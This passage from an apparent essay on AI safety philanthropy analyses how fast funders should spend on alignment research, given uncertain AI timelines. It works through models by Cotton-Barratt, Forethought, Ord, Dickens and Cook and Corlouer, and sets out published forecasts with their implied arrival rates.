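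Some people in the field go much further and think the safest approaches to alignment depend on hard philosophical problems that may take a century to solve, even if work starts today. Sceptics doubt that solving those problems would help much, and expect to do plenty of useful work once they can see what the dangerous systems look like. If the sceptics are right, the long chain of philosophical work isn't needed, and the useful chain can't begin until those systems exist.

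The history of RLHF lies between these views. Its developers took about five years to get from the first experiments to ChatGPT, with each stage building on the one before. Five years is an upper limit on how long those stages had to take, since few people worked on the method at first and a larger team might have moved faster.

Cook and Corlouer tested how the structure of research affects a funder's spending. In their model, one parameter sets whether research gets cheaper or more expensive as the stock of research grows. It gets cheaper in the highly parallelisable case, where early findings split a problem into parts that many people can tackle at once. It gets more expensive in the highly serial case, where further progress comes to depend on a few problems that only a few people can solve. Both cases led to a higher early spending rate than the neutral case between them.

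The parallelisable result makes sense because early research makes all later research cheaper. Cook and Corlouer found the serial result more surprising and left its explanation to later work. The serial result also has little bearing on Ord's skyscraper, because serial research in their model gets more expensive as the field advances, but no step has to wait for another. A funder could buy the whole chain within a year at a high price, which real serial depth would prevent.

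## Not knowing when transformative AI will arrive

Nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive, so someone deciding whether to spend this year recruiting or doing research has to weigh each option by the chance that it pays off in time. A higher arrival rate *q* makes it riskier to save money for a year, because the money is wasted if AI comes during that year.

### Return on savings against arrival rate

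Take a funder who can spend a dollar on research now or invest it and spend it *t* years later. The comparison that follows is an illustration, not a result from the literature. It assumes that every unit of research adds the same amount to the chance of success and that *q* never changes. At a return of *r*, the dollar grows by a factor of *e* to the power *rt*. The chance that AI has still not arrived is *e* to the power −*qt*. Compared with a dollar spent now, the saved dollar is worth

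$$e^{rt} \times e^{-qt} = e^{(r-q)t}$$

so saving pays only while *r* exceeds *q*. The table gives the value of a saved dollar at a return of 7 percent.

| Arrival rate (*q*) | Saved for 1 year | Saved for 5 years | Saved for 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.02 | 1.11 | 1.22 |
| 7% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 20% | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.27 |

A funder who wrongly waits loses much more research than one who wrongly spends at once. If *q* is 5 percent, spending at once produces 18 percent less research in expectation than waiting ten years. If *q* is 20 percent, waiting ten years produces 73 percent less in expectation than spending at once.

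A constant *q* of 7 percent gives a 50 percent chance that transformative AI arrives within about ten years, so a funder who earns 7 percent should save only if she expects it to take longer. (The exponentials treat *q* as a continuous rate, so a *q* of 20 percent gives an 18 percent chance of arrival within a year.) Tool growth, *g*, would favour saving, as *r* does. With diminishing returns, the funder would not spend everything at once even if *q* were high, but she could still use the comparison to decide whether to shift spending earlier or later.

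Obsolescence drops out of the rule altogether, which is surprising, because with a known arrival date it always favours waiting. If *q* is constant, the expected wait until arrival is 1/*q* years at every date on which AI has not yet come. A researcher who has waited five years is no closer to the arrival than when she began, just as a coin that has come up heads five times is no more likely to come up tails. The share of a finding's value that survives until arrival is, on average,

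$$\int_0^\infty q e^{-qs}\, e^{-\delta s}\, ds = \frac{q}{q+\delta}$$

where *s* is the wait and δ the obsolescence rate. At a *q* of 10 percent and a δ of 0.03, that share is 77 percent. It is the same for research finished this year and research finished in ten years, so it cancels when the funder compares them.

Obsolescence favours waiting only when *q* rises over time, because later research then has a shorter expected wait before transformative AI arrives. Suppose *q* is 5 percent for five years and 20 percent afterwards, and savings return 7 percent. A dollar saved for the five years is worth 1.11 times as much as a dollar spent immediately if research never ages, 1.22 times if δ is 0.03, and 1.78 times if δ is 0.164, near the top of the range of guesses for safety research. After the fifth year *q* exceeds *r*, so saving any longer reduces the expected value of the research. If *q*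 falls over time, later research has a longer expected wait, and obsolescence becomes a reason to work early.

The rule also treats *r* as independent of the arrival date, which is doubtful for a fund that holds shares in AI companies. Forethought pointed out that investments in today's leading AI companies are most valuable if AI arrives early, since a longer wait leaves more time for a slump or for rivals to overtake those companies. Such a fund would grow fastest when there is the least time to spend it, so its average return overstates what saving can buy.

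### Two models from 2015

The rule concerns when to spend, but uncertainty about the date also raises the question of which arrival date the work should prepare for. Cotton-Barratt divided the possibilities into AI *soon*, meaning roughly human-level general AI within 20 years of 2015, and AI *later*, meaning 20 to 70 years away. He left out futures in which AI takes longer than 70 years, because present work probably matters less in them. Almost everyone agreed at the time that AI later was much more likely, and he asked whether this meant the work should prepare for that case.

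In his models, the value of an extra unit of work on a problem is the chance *p* of facing the problem multiplied by the chance that the extra unit solves it. The second chance depends on how much work the problem will receive in total. Suppose the effort needed is equally likely to fall anywhere on a logarithmic scale between 100 and a million researcher-years. An extra researcher-year helps only if it completes the solution. If the total would otherwise be 1,000 researcher-years, the chance of that is about 1 in 9,200. If the total would be 10,000, an extra year is a tenth as large a step on the logarithmic scale, so the chance is about 1 in 92,000. The value of extra work is therefore inversely proportional to the total.

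With S for soon and L for later, the first model is

$$\frac{v(S)}{v(L)} = \frac{p(S)}{p(L)} \times \frac{n(S)}{n(L)} \times \frac{w(L)}{w(S)}$$

where *v* is the value of an extra unit of work now, *n* is how relevant that unit will turn out to be, given nearsightedness, and *w* is the total work the problem receives before the deadline. (Cotton-Barratt wrote *r* for this total, which here already stands for the return on savings.) The last ratio is upside down because of the one-over-the-total rule. A later arrival leaves more years for work, in a richer world, so each unit of it matters less.

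In that model, work done today has no effect on how much other people do. The second model goes to the other extreme. Work on each problem attracts more work, and the total grows exponentially until the deadline. If somebody raises the work done so far by 1 percent, the total is still 1 percent higher when AI arrives, whenever that is. Under logarithmic returns a 1 percent increase always adds the same chance of success, so the date drops out:

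$$\frac{v(S)}{v(L)} = \frac{p(S)}{p(L)} \times \frac{h(L)}{h(S)}$$

Here *h* is the total work done on the problem so far. One more unit of work raises *h* by a larger percentage when *h* is small.

Cotton-Barratt collected guesses for the four ratios from his colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute.

| Ratio | Number of guesses | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of facing it, p(S)/p(L) | 8, after a discussion | 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
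| Relevance of present work, n(S)/n(L) | 5 | 0.5 to 3 | 1.5 |
| Total work, w(L)/w(S) | 5 | 1.4 to 30 | 10 |
| Work so far, h(L)/h(S) | 5 | 1 to 10 | 3 |

The median for the first ratio is 0.22, which corresponds to an 18 percent chance that AI arrives soon, given that it arrives within 70 years. The first model gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10, or a little over 3, so extra work aimed at early arrival is worth about three times as much as work aimed at late arrival. The second gives 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, so work aimed at late arrival is worth about 1.5 times as much.

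These are guesses by a handful of people at one institute, and they vary a lot. In the first model, multiplying the lowest guesses together gives 0.12 and multiplying the highest gives 153. Cotton-Barratt warned that switching from one person's estimates to another's could reverse the conclusion. The first model is biased towards the early problem because it ignores growth, and the second is biased towards the later one because it assumes growth never levels off. Since the errors run in opposite directions, he expected the truth to lie between the two models. That would mean that neither kind of work is orders of magnitude better than the other, and that a very good opportunity in either is probably better than an ordinary one in the other.

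In these models, the planner should value an extra researcher-year by averaging one over the total work, rather than the total itself, which increases the value of preparing for neglected futures. If transformative AI arrives early and the total by then is equally likely to be 100 or 1,000 researcher-years, the average total is 550, but an extra year is worth as much as it would be with a known total of about 180. Most of that value comes from the case where only 100 researcher-years have been done.

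Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that more people should work on scenarios in which AI arrives early, partly because he suspected that people would avoid such work even when it was worth doing. It is hard to ask someone to spend 20 years on a scenario that will very probably look, in hindsight, as though it was never going to happen. But he also warned that a large effort could give the impression that AI was certainly coming soon. If it didn't, the field could lose credibility and then find it harder to get attention for the more likely case.

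His "soon" window closes in 2035, and fewer people now consider arrival by then a remote possibility. If the other medians still held, the second model would favour work on early arrival once its probability passed 25 percent. But the ratio of past work has surely changed too, because much of the work since 2015 concerns the systems companies are building now. If the two problems have had equal amounts of work, that ratio falls to 1 and the model favours whichever scenario is more likely.

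### Whether early arrival offers more leverage

Both of Cotton-Barratt's models treat an averted catastrophe as equally valuable whenever it would have happened. Forethought's research note of January 2026 drops that assumption. It defines *leverage* as the good that a given effort does if a particular scenario occurs, and accounts for the scenario's probability separately. People who favour preparing for early arrival usually argue that such preparation is neglected and that the risk of AI seizing control is higher if it arrives early. Forethought accepted both points and also considered how good the future would be if AI did not seize control, a factor it thought they had overlooked.

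Avoiding a takeover by AI is worth less if a few people then seize power, or if war or engineered pandemics follow. Forethought rated 2035 as a better arrival date than 2027 or 2045. In the 2027 scenario, it expected very fast progress once AI research was automated, which would make it easier for one company or government to dominate the rest. By 2045 institutions would have had more time to prepare, but China would be about as likely as the United States to lead, and Forethought considered greater influence for authoritarian governments a large loss.

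Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, the newsletter edition of the note, gives two people's separate estimates of the value of the future in each scenario. One person's estimates were 0.21 for 2027, 0.27 for 2035 and 0.14 for 2045, and the other's were 0.044, 0.068 and 0.043. Their absolute figures differ by a factor of about three to five, but the ratios are close. The future after a 2035 arrival is worth 1.29 times as much as after a 2027 arrival on the first set of guesses and 1.54 times as much on the second. Lowering the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore do as much good as lowering it by roughly 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario.

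This correction is modest compared with the spread in the older guesses. If 2027 counts as soon and 2035 as later, it reduces the 3.3 from Cotton-Barratt's first model to between 2.1 and 2.6. The two estimators also had little confidence in their numbers. They first expected longer waits to lead to better futures, but came to find this far from obvious. They wrote that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, might rank the 2027 scenario first. They considered the idea of taking the future's value into account more important than their result.

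The note differs more from Cotton-Barratt's models in its treatment of resources. The effective altruism community, which supplies much of the field's money and labour, has grown by 10 to 25 percent a year. Eight more years at those rates would make it two to six times as large. Forethought also expected governments and other funders to recognise the risk in that time, leaving fewer good opportunities for the community. The community might also lose influence, because many safety researchers now work at or with the leading companies and would have much less access to a government project, especially a Chinese one.

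Forethought tentatively favoured focusing on scenarios where transformative AI is more than ten years away for work that improves the future if AI does not seize control, such as preventing coups that use AI. This work matters only if society avoids an AI takeover, which Forethought thought more likely if transformative AI arrives later. Whether to prepare for early or late arrival therefore depends partly on which problem deserves the effort. The argument that people who can start immediately should prepare for 2027 holds only if they care mainly about AI takeover. Someone worried about how people will share power afterwards has a reason to prepare for 2045.

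### Planning for a wide range of dates

Ord's March 2026 essay *Broad Timelines* argues against picking a side. Well-informed people disagree widely about when AI will transform the world, and anyone who settles on a narrow range has to assume that nearly all the others see the question less clearly. Many of them have wide ranges themselves. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario and is a leading advocate of early dates, thought at the time that 2028 was the most likely year for the arrival of AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. Yet he gave only a 27 percent chance of its arriving by then, with a median of 2030 and a 10 percent chance of a date beyond 2050.

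Ord's median estimate for transformative AI was 2038, with an 80 percent interval from 3 to 100 years. He defined transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that was doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. He compared a minister who uses the uncertainty to choose a convenient date with a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Waiting for the uncertainty to clear is no better, since it probably won't until transformative AI is already arriving.

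He therefore wanted governments, academics and civil society to do much more to prepare for early arrival. But he suspected that people already working on AI safety had gone beyond hedging and were betting on an early date, though he admitted that it was hard to know the full range of the field's work. He thought they were undervaluing projects that take five years or more to produce results, such as founding a research field or completing a PhD.

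Ord's example was a book, which takes about five years from the first plan to having an effect. He put the chance of transformative AI within five years at one in five, so the book keeps 80 percent of the value it would otherwise have. If a person's best long project is worth twice her best short one, that loss is too small to change her choice. Ord also argued that safety work is more neglected now than it will be, so an hour of direct work is worth more if done soon. He thought this was sometimes a stronger reason against long projects than the risk of finishing too late. He guessed that somebody whose best option takes five to ten years to have an effect should keep to it about half the time.

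If transformative AI arrived late, the world would also be different by then. Ord noted that there were no large language models nine years before his essay, and that by 2035 other companies might lead, China might make its own advanced chips, and public opinion on AI regulation might have shifted greatly. Nearsightedness therefore applies to politics too, and plans that depend on the present leaders of particular companies or governments lose value with each year of delay. Ord advised people to avoid statements that would discredit them if AI came late, much as Cotton-Barratt had.

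One reader accepted most of Ord's argument but thought that most people should concentrate on early arrival. The reader argued that early scenarios are riskier and closer to the present world, which makes it easier to design useful work for them. The reader also expected this work to be more useful in later scenarios than work designed for a late arrival would be in early ones. Another reader doubted that focusing on early arrival was so harmless, because AI companies justify racing ahead by saying the technology is coming soon anyway. Forethought agreed that work on early scenarios builds a research community that can turn to other problems, but thought that some preparation for a late arrival has to begin now.

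The first reader also had different odds, with a 25 percent chance of full automation of AI research within two and a half years and a 50 percent chance within five. On those odds, Ord's five-year book loses half its value rather than a fifth. Much of the disagreement would disappear if the two agreed on *q*.

### Forecasts in late 2026

A forecast that gives a chance *P* of arrival within *t* years implies an average arrival rate of

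$$q = \frac{-\ln(1-P)}{t}$$

and the published forecasts now imply rates that differ by a factor of more than 20. Those of the AI Futures Project have moved furthest. In April 2026 AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, reported only slightly shorter forecasts in August.

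In November METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3, and guessed that AI itself caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was speeding progress up 1.7 times. In August, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of a speedup that large by November below 4 percent.

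Lifland and colleagues all now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, meaning roughly an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the best human researchers without any AI. Their forecasting methods gave medians from February 2027 to mid-2028 for its arrival. They also see a 35 to 65 percent chance that, before 2028, AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks, the milestone that ends a takeoff. They published in a hurry and warned of possible modelling errors, though they doubted that these would change the main conclusions. They had not settled why their earlier model had failed.

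Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thought some people were overreacting. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50 percent, "but not so far under". He would be surprised, though not shocked, if none was close by the end of 2028. He also reported that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought an AI takeover was possible within 6 to 12 months. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, reported in late November that Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, had raised his chance of AGI by 2028 from 50 to 65 percent.

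Among forecasters with longer timelines, Ord kept his median at 2038 in an August interview but could not rule out arrival within nine months (Wiblin, 2026, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*). Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, had a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work when Ord cited him in March.

| Forecast | Milestone | Implied *q* |
|---|---|---|
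| Lifland and colleagues: 35 to 65% before 2028 | Beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 38 to 92% |
| Mowshowitz: somewhat under 50% in 2027, read as 40 to 50% | Superhuman AI Researcher | 46 to 62% |
| Legg: 65% by the end of 2028 | AGI | 50% |
| Ord: 20% within five years, median 2038 | Transformative AI | 4.5%, then about 6% |
| Erdil: median 2045 | Full automation of remote work | 3.5% |

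Part of the gap between the forecasts comes from their different milestones. An AI could replace a company's researchers some time before it doubled the world's rate of technological progress. The fast forecasts from Lifland and colleagues also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. If a planner accepts a 50 percent chance of arrival before 2028 on that assumption but sees a 30 percent chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent it, her overall estimate falls to 35 percent, and *q* falls from 61 to 38 percent.

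The evidence on the two sides also comes partly from different companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam argues that forecasts based on METR's benchmark tasks greatly overstate how long a task AI can complete in real work. At OpenAI, the length of real tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than the *AI 2027* scenario or an extension of METR's trend would predict. METR's November estimate is about Anthropic, but Naam used little or no data from that company because he said it had not released enough detail. Both findings could be right if AI speeds up one company's research more than another's, or if research can accelerate before AI handles long tasks alone. Naam's evidence weakens the case for the highest rates in the table, but it doesn't provide an arrival date.

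If savings return 7 percent, the linear rule implies spending now under every fast forecast. A dollar saved for one year is worth between 43 and 73 cents at the rates implied by Lifland and colleagues. At Ord's rates it is worth slightly more than a dollar, so saving is better, though with a 5 percent return that would stop being true around 2029.

Ord's range also implies that *q* changes over time. He gave a 10 percent chance of arrival within three years, which makes *q* about 3.5 percent at first. It then rises to about 6 percent until 2038, after which it drops below 2 percent because his remaining probability is spread over many decades. Kokotajlo's March forecast has a similar shape at higher rates, with *q* at about 12 percent until January 2029, 17 percent for the next four years and 11 percent for the four after that. On such forecasts, obsolescence slightly favours waiting at first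 and later favours working sooner.

Someone who cannot decide between the camps should weigh both views rather than take a date in the middle. Suppose she gives equal weight to a constant *q* of 50 percent and one of 5 percent. Her average rate begins at 27.5 percent. If three years pass without transformative AI, the fast view becomes much less likely and her rate falls to about 14 percent. It takes nearly seven years to fall below 7 percent. A dollar saved for one year is worth 84 cents to her, and a dollar saved for ten years is worth 62 cents.

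With these two rates and a 7 percent return, waiting a year is worthwhile only if she gives the fast view less than about a 5 percent chance of being right. The main thing that could justify waiting is better research tools, which would probably also arrive sooner if the fast view is right.

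## How fast to spend a fund

A funder can compare the return on savings with the arrival rate to see whether to favour spending or saving, but the comparison doesn't show how much of her fund to spend this year. Two models estimate the yearly share, which never exceeds 5 percent in the earlier model and reaches 35 percent in the later one.

### A model that values leftover money

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* (Dickens, 2021) tests the intuition that a funder should spend faster if AGI is coming sooner. In its model, all donors to safety research act as one. They start with a fixed sum and decide once a decade, for two centuries, how much of it to spend, while the rest earns a return. They don't know when AGI will arrive or how much research it will take to make it safe. Both follow a log-normal distribution, so AGI is as likely to take more than twice the median time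 as less than half of it.

If the donors have bought enough research when AGI arrives, they receive a benefit equal to the logarithm of the money they have left. If they haven't, everyone dies and the benefit is zero. They therefore maximise

$$\sum_t p_t \,\Pr(N \le B_t)\,\ln M_t$$

where *p* is the chance that AGI arrives in decade *t*, *N* is the spending that safety requires, *B* is what the donors have spent by then and *M* is what they have left.

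| Median date of AGI | Best schedule |
|---|---|
| 10 years away | 5% a year for the first decade, then 1 to 2% |
| About 2050 | Rises to a peak of 3% a year |
| 100 years away | Nothing for 50 years, then about 1% a year |

The donors save everything while AGI is very unlikely within the decade, spend most heavily around the median date for AGI, and cut back if that date passes without it.

These low rates depend on the value given to leftover money. In an earlier draft, Dickens gave it no value, and the donors spent a much larger share each decade and, under some conditions, everything they had. He changed the model because he thought the draft made the question trivial, since donors who can buy only safety research will buy a lot of it. A reader objected that if a friendly AGI secures humanity's whole future, leftover money matters little compared with the chance of reaching that outcome.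 Dickens replied that he had no settled view of what the world would be like after AGI.

As Dickens describes the model, the logarithm also makes its answer depend on the unit of money. Spending half of a 4-billion-dollar fund lowers the logarithm by 3 percent if the fund is measured in dollars (from 22.1 to 21.4) and by half if it is measured in billions of dollars (from 1.39 to 0.69). Because extinction always counts as zero, the choice of unit changes how much safety is worth buying in the model. The 5 percent ceiling is therefore weak evidence for slow spending.

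Five years later he assumed that money has no use after the "singularity", his word for the moment when AI transforms everything. Dickens (2026), in *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, was deciding how fast to give away his own donor-advised fund, an account whose money must go to charity. Early gifts can compound and later gifts are better informed. He could not tell which mattered more, so he chose to give equal yearly amounts up to any known date. If the singularity is equally likely to come in 5 or 10 years, he puts half the money on each schedule, which means giving 15 percent a year for five years and 5 percent a year for the next five. For a whole distribution of dates, the share of the original fund to give in year *t* is

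$$\int_t^{\infty} \frac{p(s)}{s}\,ds$$

where *p*(*s*) is the probability density of arrival at time *s*. With a median of seven years, he would give about 20 percent in the first year and less each year after that. Stretching all the dates to a ten-year median lowers the first gift to 14 percent, still nearly three times the rate in his 2021 model for the same median. The 2026 model ignores research altogether, so the comparison is loose, but most of the gap probably comes from what money is worth after AGI.

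### One fund and one stock of research

Cook and Corlouer also gave leftover money no value. Their funder maximises the chance that AGI goes well, and users can reduce the model to one fund, *M*, from which she spends *x* a year, and one stock of research, *R*. Both follow the equations given at the start, without obsolescence, and the funder maximises

$$U = \int_0^\infty p(t)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-l(R(t)-R_0)}}\,dt$$

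*U* is the chance of success averaged over the possible arrival dates. The fraction inside the integral is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. It reaches 50 percent when the stock of research equals *R*₀, and *l* sets its steepness. One more unit of research adds 0.09 × *l* to the chance of success when that chance is 10 percent, 0.25 × *l* when it is 50 percent, and almost nothing when it is near 100 percent.

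The funder has to choose a whole path of spending, and optimal control theory is the branch of mathematics for such choices. It attaches a shadow price to each stock. The price of money, *v* with subscript *M*, is the amount by which one more dollar at time *t* would raise *U*, and the price of research is the same thing for one more unit of research. On the best path these prices satisfy

$$v_R\,\eta x^{\eta-1} = v_M \qquad \frac{dv_M}{dt} = -r\,v_M \qquad \frac{dv_R}{dt} = -p(t)\,Q'(R)$$

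where *Q* is the logistic function and *Q′* its slope. By the first condition, the last dollar spent must buy research worth exactly as much as a dollar kept. By the second, money loses value at the rate *r*, because a dollar held earlier has longer to grow. By the third, research loses value as possible arrival dates pass, since it can no longer help on those dates. The stocks have known starting values, while the price of research has to end at zero and the fund has to run out. A computer searches for a path that meets the conditions at both ends.

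A simplified case shows what drives the answer. It is an illustration and not one of Cook and Corlouer's results. If *r* and *q* are constant and every unit of research adds the same amount to the chance of success, the conditions reduce to a fixed share of the remaining fund:

$$\frac{x}{M} = \frac{q - \eta r}{1-\eta}$$

The table gives this share for η = 0.3. All rates are continuous, so a 41 percent return means the money grows by half every year.

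| Arrival rate (*q*) | Return of 5% | Return of 20% | Return of 41% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | save everything | save everything |
| 10% | 12% | 6% | save everything |
| 20% | 26% | 20% | 11% |
| 50% | 69% | 63% | 54% |

With *q* constant, obsolescence again has no effect on the share spent each year, and any yearly discount rate adds to *q*. A funder who faces an arrival rate of 20 percent spends about a quarter of her remaining money each year, whereas under the all-or-nothing rule she would spend everything at once.

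A funder can miss the ideal share by a wide margin and lose little research. If *q* is 20 percent and *r* is 7 percent, the ideal share is 26 percent a year, but any share between 10 and 60 percent produces at least 92 percent as much research in expectation. Only slow spending loses a lot. At 4 percent a year, the funder gets 77 percent as much research as at the ideal share.

### Adding influence

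The full model has a second stock, *influence*, which Cook and Corlouer define as control over how AGI is developed. It covers personal contacts at AI companies as well as government policy. The funder divides her spending between research and influence:

$$\frac{dM}{dt} = r(t)M - x_R - x_I$$

$$\frac{dR}{dt} = x_R^{\eta_R} R^{\alpha_R} - \delta_R R \qquad\qquad \frac{dI}{dt} = c(t)\,x_I^{\eta_I} I^{\alpha_I} - \delta_I I$$

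The exponents α make each stock cheaper (if positive) or more expensive (if negative) as it grows. They set α at 0 for research and 0.3 for influence, because trusted people find it easier to win more trust. The factor *c*(*t*) is how much influence a dollar buys compared with 2015. They put it at 0.6 in 2022 and expected it to eventually fall to 0.02 as competition to influence AI developers increased.

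Research and influence combine into *preparedness*, *S*, which takes the place of research in the S-curve:

$$S = \left(\gamma R^{\beta} + (1-\gamma) I^{\beta}\right)^{1/\beta} \qquad Q = \frac{1}{1+e^{-l(S-S_0)}} \qquad U = \int_0^\infty Q(t)\,p(t)\,e^{-dt}\,dt$$

Here γ is the weight on research, which they set at 0.6. The exponent β sets how well one stock can replace the other. At β = 1 they are perfect substitutes, and at very low values the scarcer one limits their combined effect. They set β at 0.3 because they think alignment is mainly a technical problem but can't be solved in practice without influencing the developers. The discount rate *d* accounts for the risk of other catastrophes that would make the work pointless.

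| Input | Value | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fund for AI risk in 2022 | $4 billion | $1 to 15 billion |
| Yearly growth of the fund at first | 20% | 5 to 40% |
| Yearly growth of the fund eventually | 8.5% | 3 to 15% |
| η for research | 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.6 |
| η for influence | 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| Decay rate of influence | 0.25 | 0.15 to 3 |
| Discount rate | 2% | 0.5 to 5% |

At that decay rate, influence loses half its value in 2.8 years, compared with 23 years for research. Influence decays faster because a company that listens to safety advocates may lose its lead to one that does not. This is a strong reason to buy influence close to when it will matter, although its rising price is a reason to buy it early.

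### The results

Cook and Corlouer solved the model for nine cases, varying the median date of AGI and how hard it is to make AGI go well. If AGI had arrived in 2022, the chance of success would have been 25 percent in the easy cases, 10 percent in the medium cases and 4 percent in the hard cases. The S-curve is flatter in the harder cases. Each cell below gives the average share of the fund spent per year until 2030, followed by the gain over a fixed plan that spends 2 percent a year on research and 2 percent on influence.

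| Difficulty | Median 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25%; gain 37.6% | 18%; gain 18.4% | 15%; gain 11.8% |
| Medium | 30%; gain 39.3% | 12%; gain 14.9% | 10%; gain 12.0% |
| Hard | 35%; gain 12.3% | 8%; gain 5.85% | 5%; gain 1.55% |

The spending shares are rounded, and the write-up's figures for the hard cases vary slightly from place to place. The gains are relative, so a 15 percent gain raises a 28 percent chance of success to about 32 percent. Spending is split roughly equally between research and influence, but spending on influence falls faster after 2030 as its price rises.

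All nine shares are higher than the share funders were spending at the time, which Cook and Corlouer put at 3 percent a year at most. They are also higher than the simple formula implies. At the median dates, the three timelines have arrival rates of about 14, 4 and 3 percent. With a return of 8.5 percent and a discount rate of 2 percent, the formula gives shares of 20, 5 and 3.5 percent. The difference presumably comes from what the formula leaves out, chiefly the rising price of influence and the S-curve.

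The S-curve explains why the hard case has both the highest and the lowest share in the table. The inputs imply that preparedness in 2022 was about 5 units short of the curve's steepest point in the easy case, 22 in the medium case and 64 in the hard case. A funder who expects AGI by 2030 has no time to let her money grow, so if success is hard she spends quickly to get as far up the curve as she can. One who expects it around 2050 can invest for years and buy a much larger increase in preparedness later. The gain over the fixed plan is small in the hard case because the curve is flat, so no schedule changes the outcome much.

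The funder's wealth matters for a similar reason. A fund ten times as large spends a much larger share of its money each year because it can soon reach the steep part of the curve, while a fund a tenth as large saves to reach that part later. The table gives the chance of success, discounted at 2 percent a year, under the best schedule for each size of fund.

| Starting fund | Discounted chance of success |
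|---|---|
| $400 million | 9.2% |
| $2 billion | 21.9% |
| $4 billion | 31.7% |
| $6 billion | 38.6% |
| $40 billion | 66.8% |

Diminishing returns to yearly spending here outweigh the S-curve, which could in principle make the second billion worth more than the first. Each extra billion adds about 8 percentage points to the chance of success between 400 million and 2 billion dollars, but less than one point between 6 and 40 billion.

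Sometimes a funder should plan for an arrival date she considers unlikely. Cook and Corlouer found a case in which a funder whose median date for transformative AI is 2030 saves for a later arrival, because success is nearly impossible at first (0.1 percent in 2022) but feasible after a few decades of growth, the discount rate is low, and research can largely replace influence. They also found a case in which a funder with a 2050 median spends fast from the beginning, because research cannot replace influence and influence decays or becomes expensive quickly. They thought this second case deserved more study because the chance to act on it would soon be gone.

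### A reserve for the last months

A funder may learn that AGI is about to arrive, for instance because the leading company has built it and is holding it back as unsafe. Cook and Corlouer call this a *fire alarm*. The funder then spends part of her remaining money on last-minute research and influence. Cook guessed that she would have half a year, the time a less cautious company might need to catch up, with an interval from one month to two years. He also guessed that she could spend only a tenth of the money in that time, because she might doubt that the alarm was real and could not sell every asset or make every grant quickly enough.

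With an alarm that allows a tenth of the fund to be spent over six months, the chance of success is 36 percent higher than without one. If the alarm allows a fifth to be spent over a year, the chance is 56 percent higher. The funder also spends more before the alarm, although a late opportunity to spend might be expected to encourage saving. Cook and Corlouer suspected that the opportunity works like extra starting wealth, which raises spending in their model.

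A flaw in the calculation makes these figures unreliable. Cook expected panic and secrecy to make money much less useful during the alarm, so he lowered the exponent η for research from 0.3 to 0.05. But when a sum of money is raised to two different powers, the ratio of the results depends on the unit. Spending a tenth of 4 billion dollars over six months is a rate of 800 million dollars a year. Measured in millions, that rate buys 5 times as much research at the ordinary exponent as at the alarm exponent. Measured in dollars, it buys 168 times as much, and measured in billions, it buys slightly less.

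Phil Trammell, an economist who had worked with Sempere, pointed this out after reading the model quickly, and judged its mistakes large enough to make the numerical conclusions unreliable. Cook later called the treatment of the alarm "subtly problematic" and said he had not recomputed the results. The nine cases assume no alarm, and Cook said their spending rates are probably too high if there will be many good uses for money after an alarm, which is the opposite of the published finding that an alarm raises earlier spending. The effect of a reserve on the rest of the schedule is therefore unsettled, and depends heavily on how much anyone can achieve in a short window.

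### How much the numbers can bear

The model has about 40 inputs that a user can set, and Cook's values for them are guesses. The equations also have no exact solution, so the schedule is found by numerical search, which can stop at one that is better than similar schedules but not the best overall. This is partly why the published gains over the fixed plan are lower bounds.

η never changes over time, which matters most for the high spending rates. Cook and Corlouer estimated that Open Philanthropy spent 80 million dollars on AI risk in 2021, and that the FTX Foundation's Future Fund had granted about 31 million in just over a year. Spending 35 percent of a 4-billion-dollar fund would have meant 1.4 billion in the first year, nearly 13 times as much. At η = 0.3 this would have doubled the rate of progress. In practice, a handful of grantmakers could not have found and checked that many projects,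 though Cook and Corlouer thought that returns might diminish less steeply once grantmakers had seeded new organisations. A reader of the model suspected that such a sudden increase would do harm, partly by giving the funders a reputation for waste. If so, a gradual rise towards a high rate is a better reading of the results than an immediate jump.

The model accounts for research by others only through a crude adjustment, which Cook and Corlouer considered its greatest weakness, especially if AGI is far away. It also leaves out the possibility of delaying AGI by spending on influence, and it assumes the funder controls all the money, so nobody else reacts to what she does.

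To test how much the answer depends on particular guesses, Cook added a simulation that drew nearly all the inputs at random from wide ranges and let investments lose value in some years. The best plan with a single fixed rate spent 4 to 6 percent a year, and the best plan with one rate until 2030 and another afterwards spent about 8 percent and then 6. Cook cautioned that he had used few samples and that the rates would probably be higher without last-minute spending. Even so, most of the advantage over a fixed 4 percent seems to disappear once the funder is unsure about everything at once. The high rates in the nine cases apply to a funder who is confident about the date of AGI.

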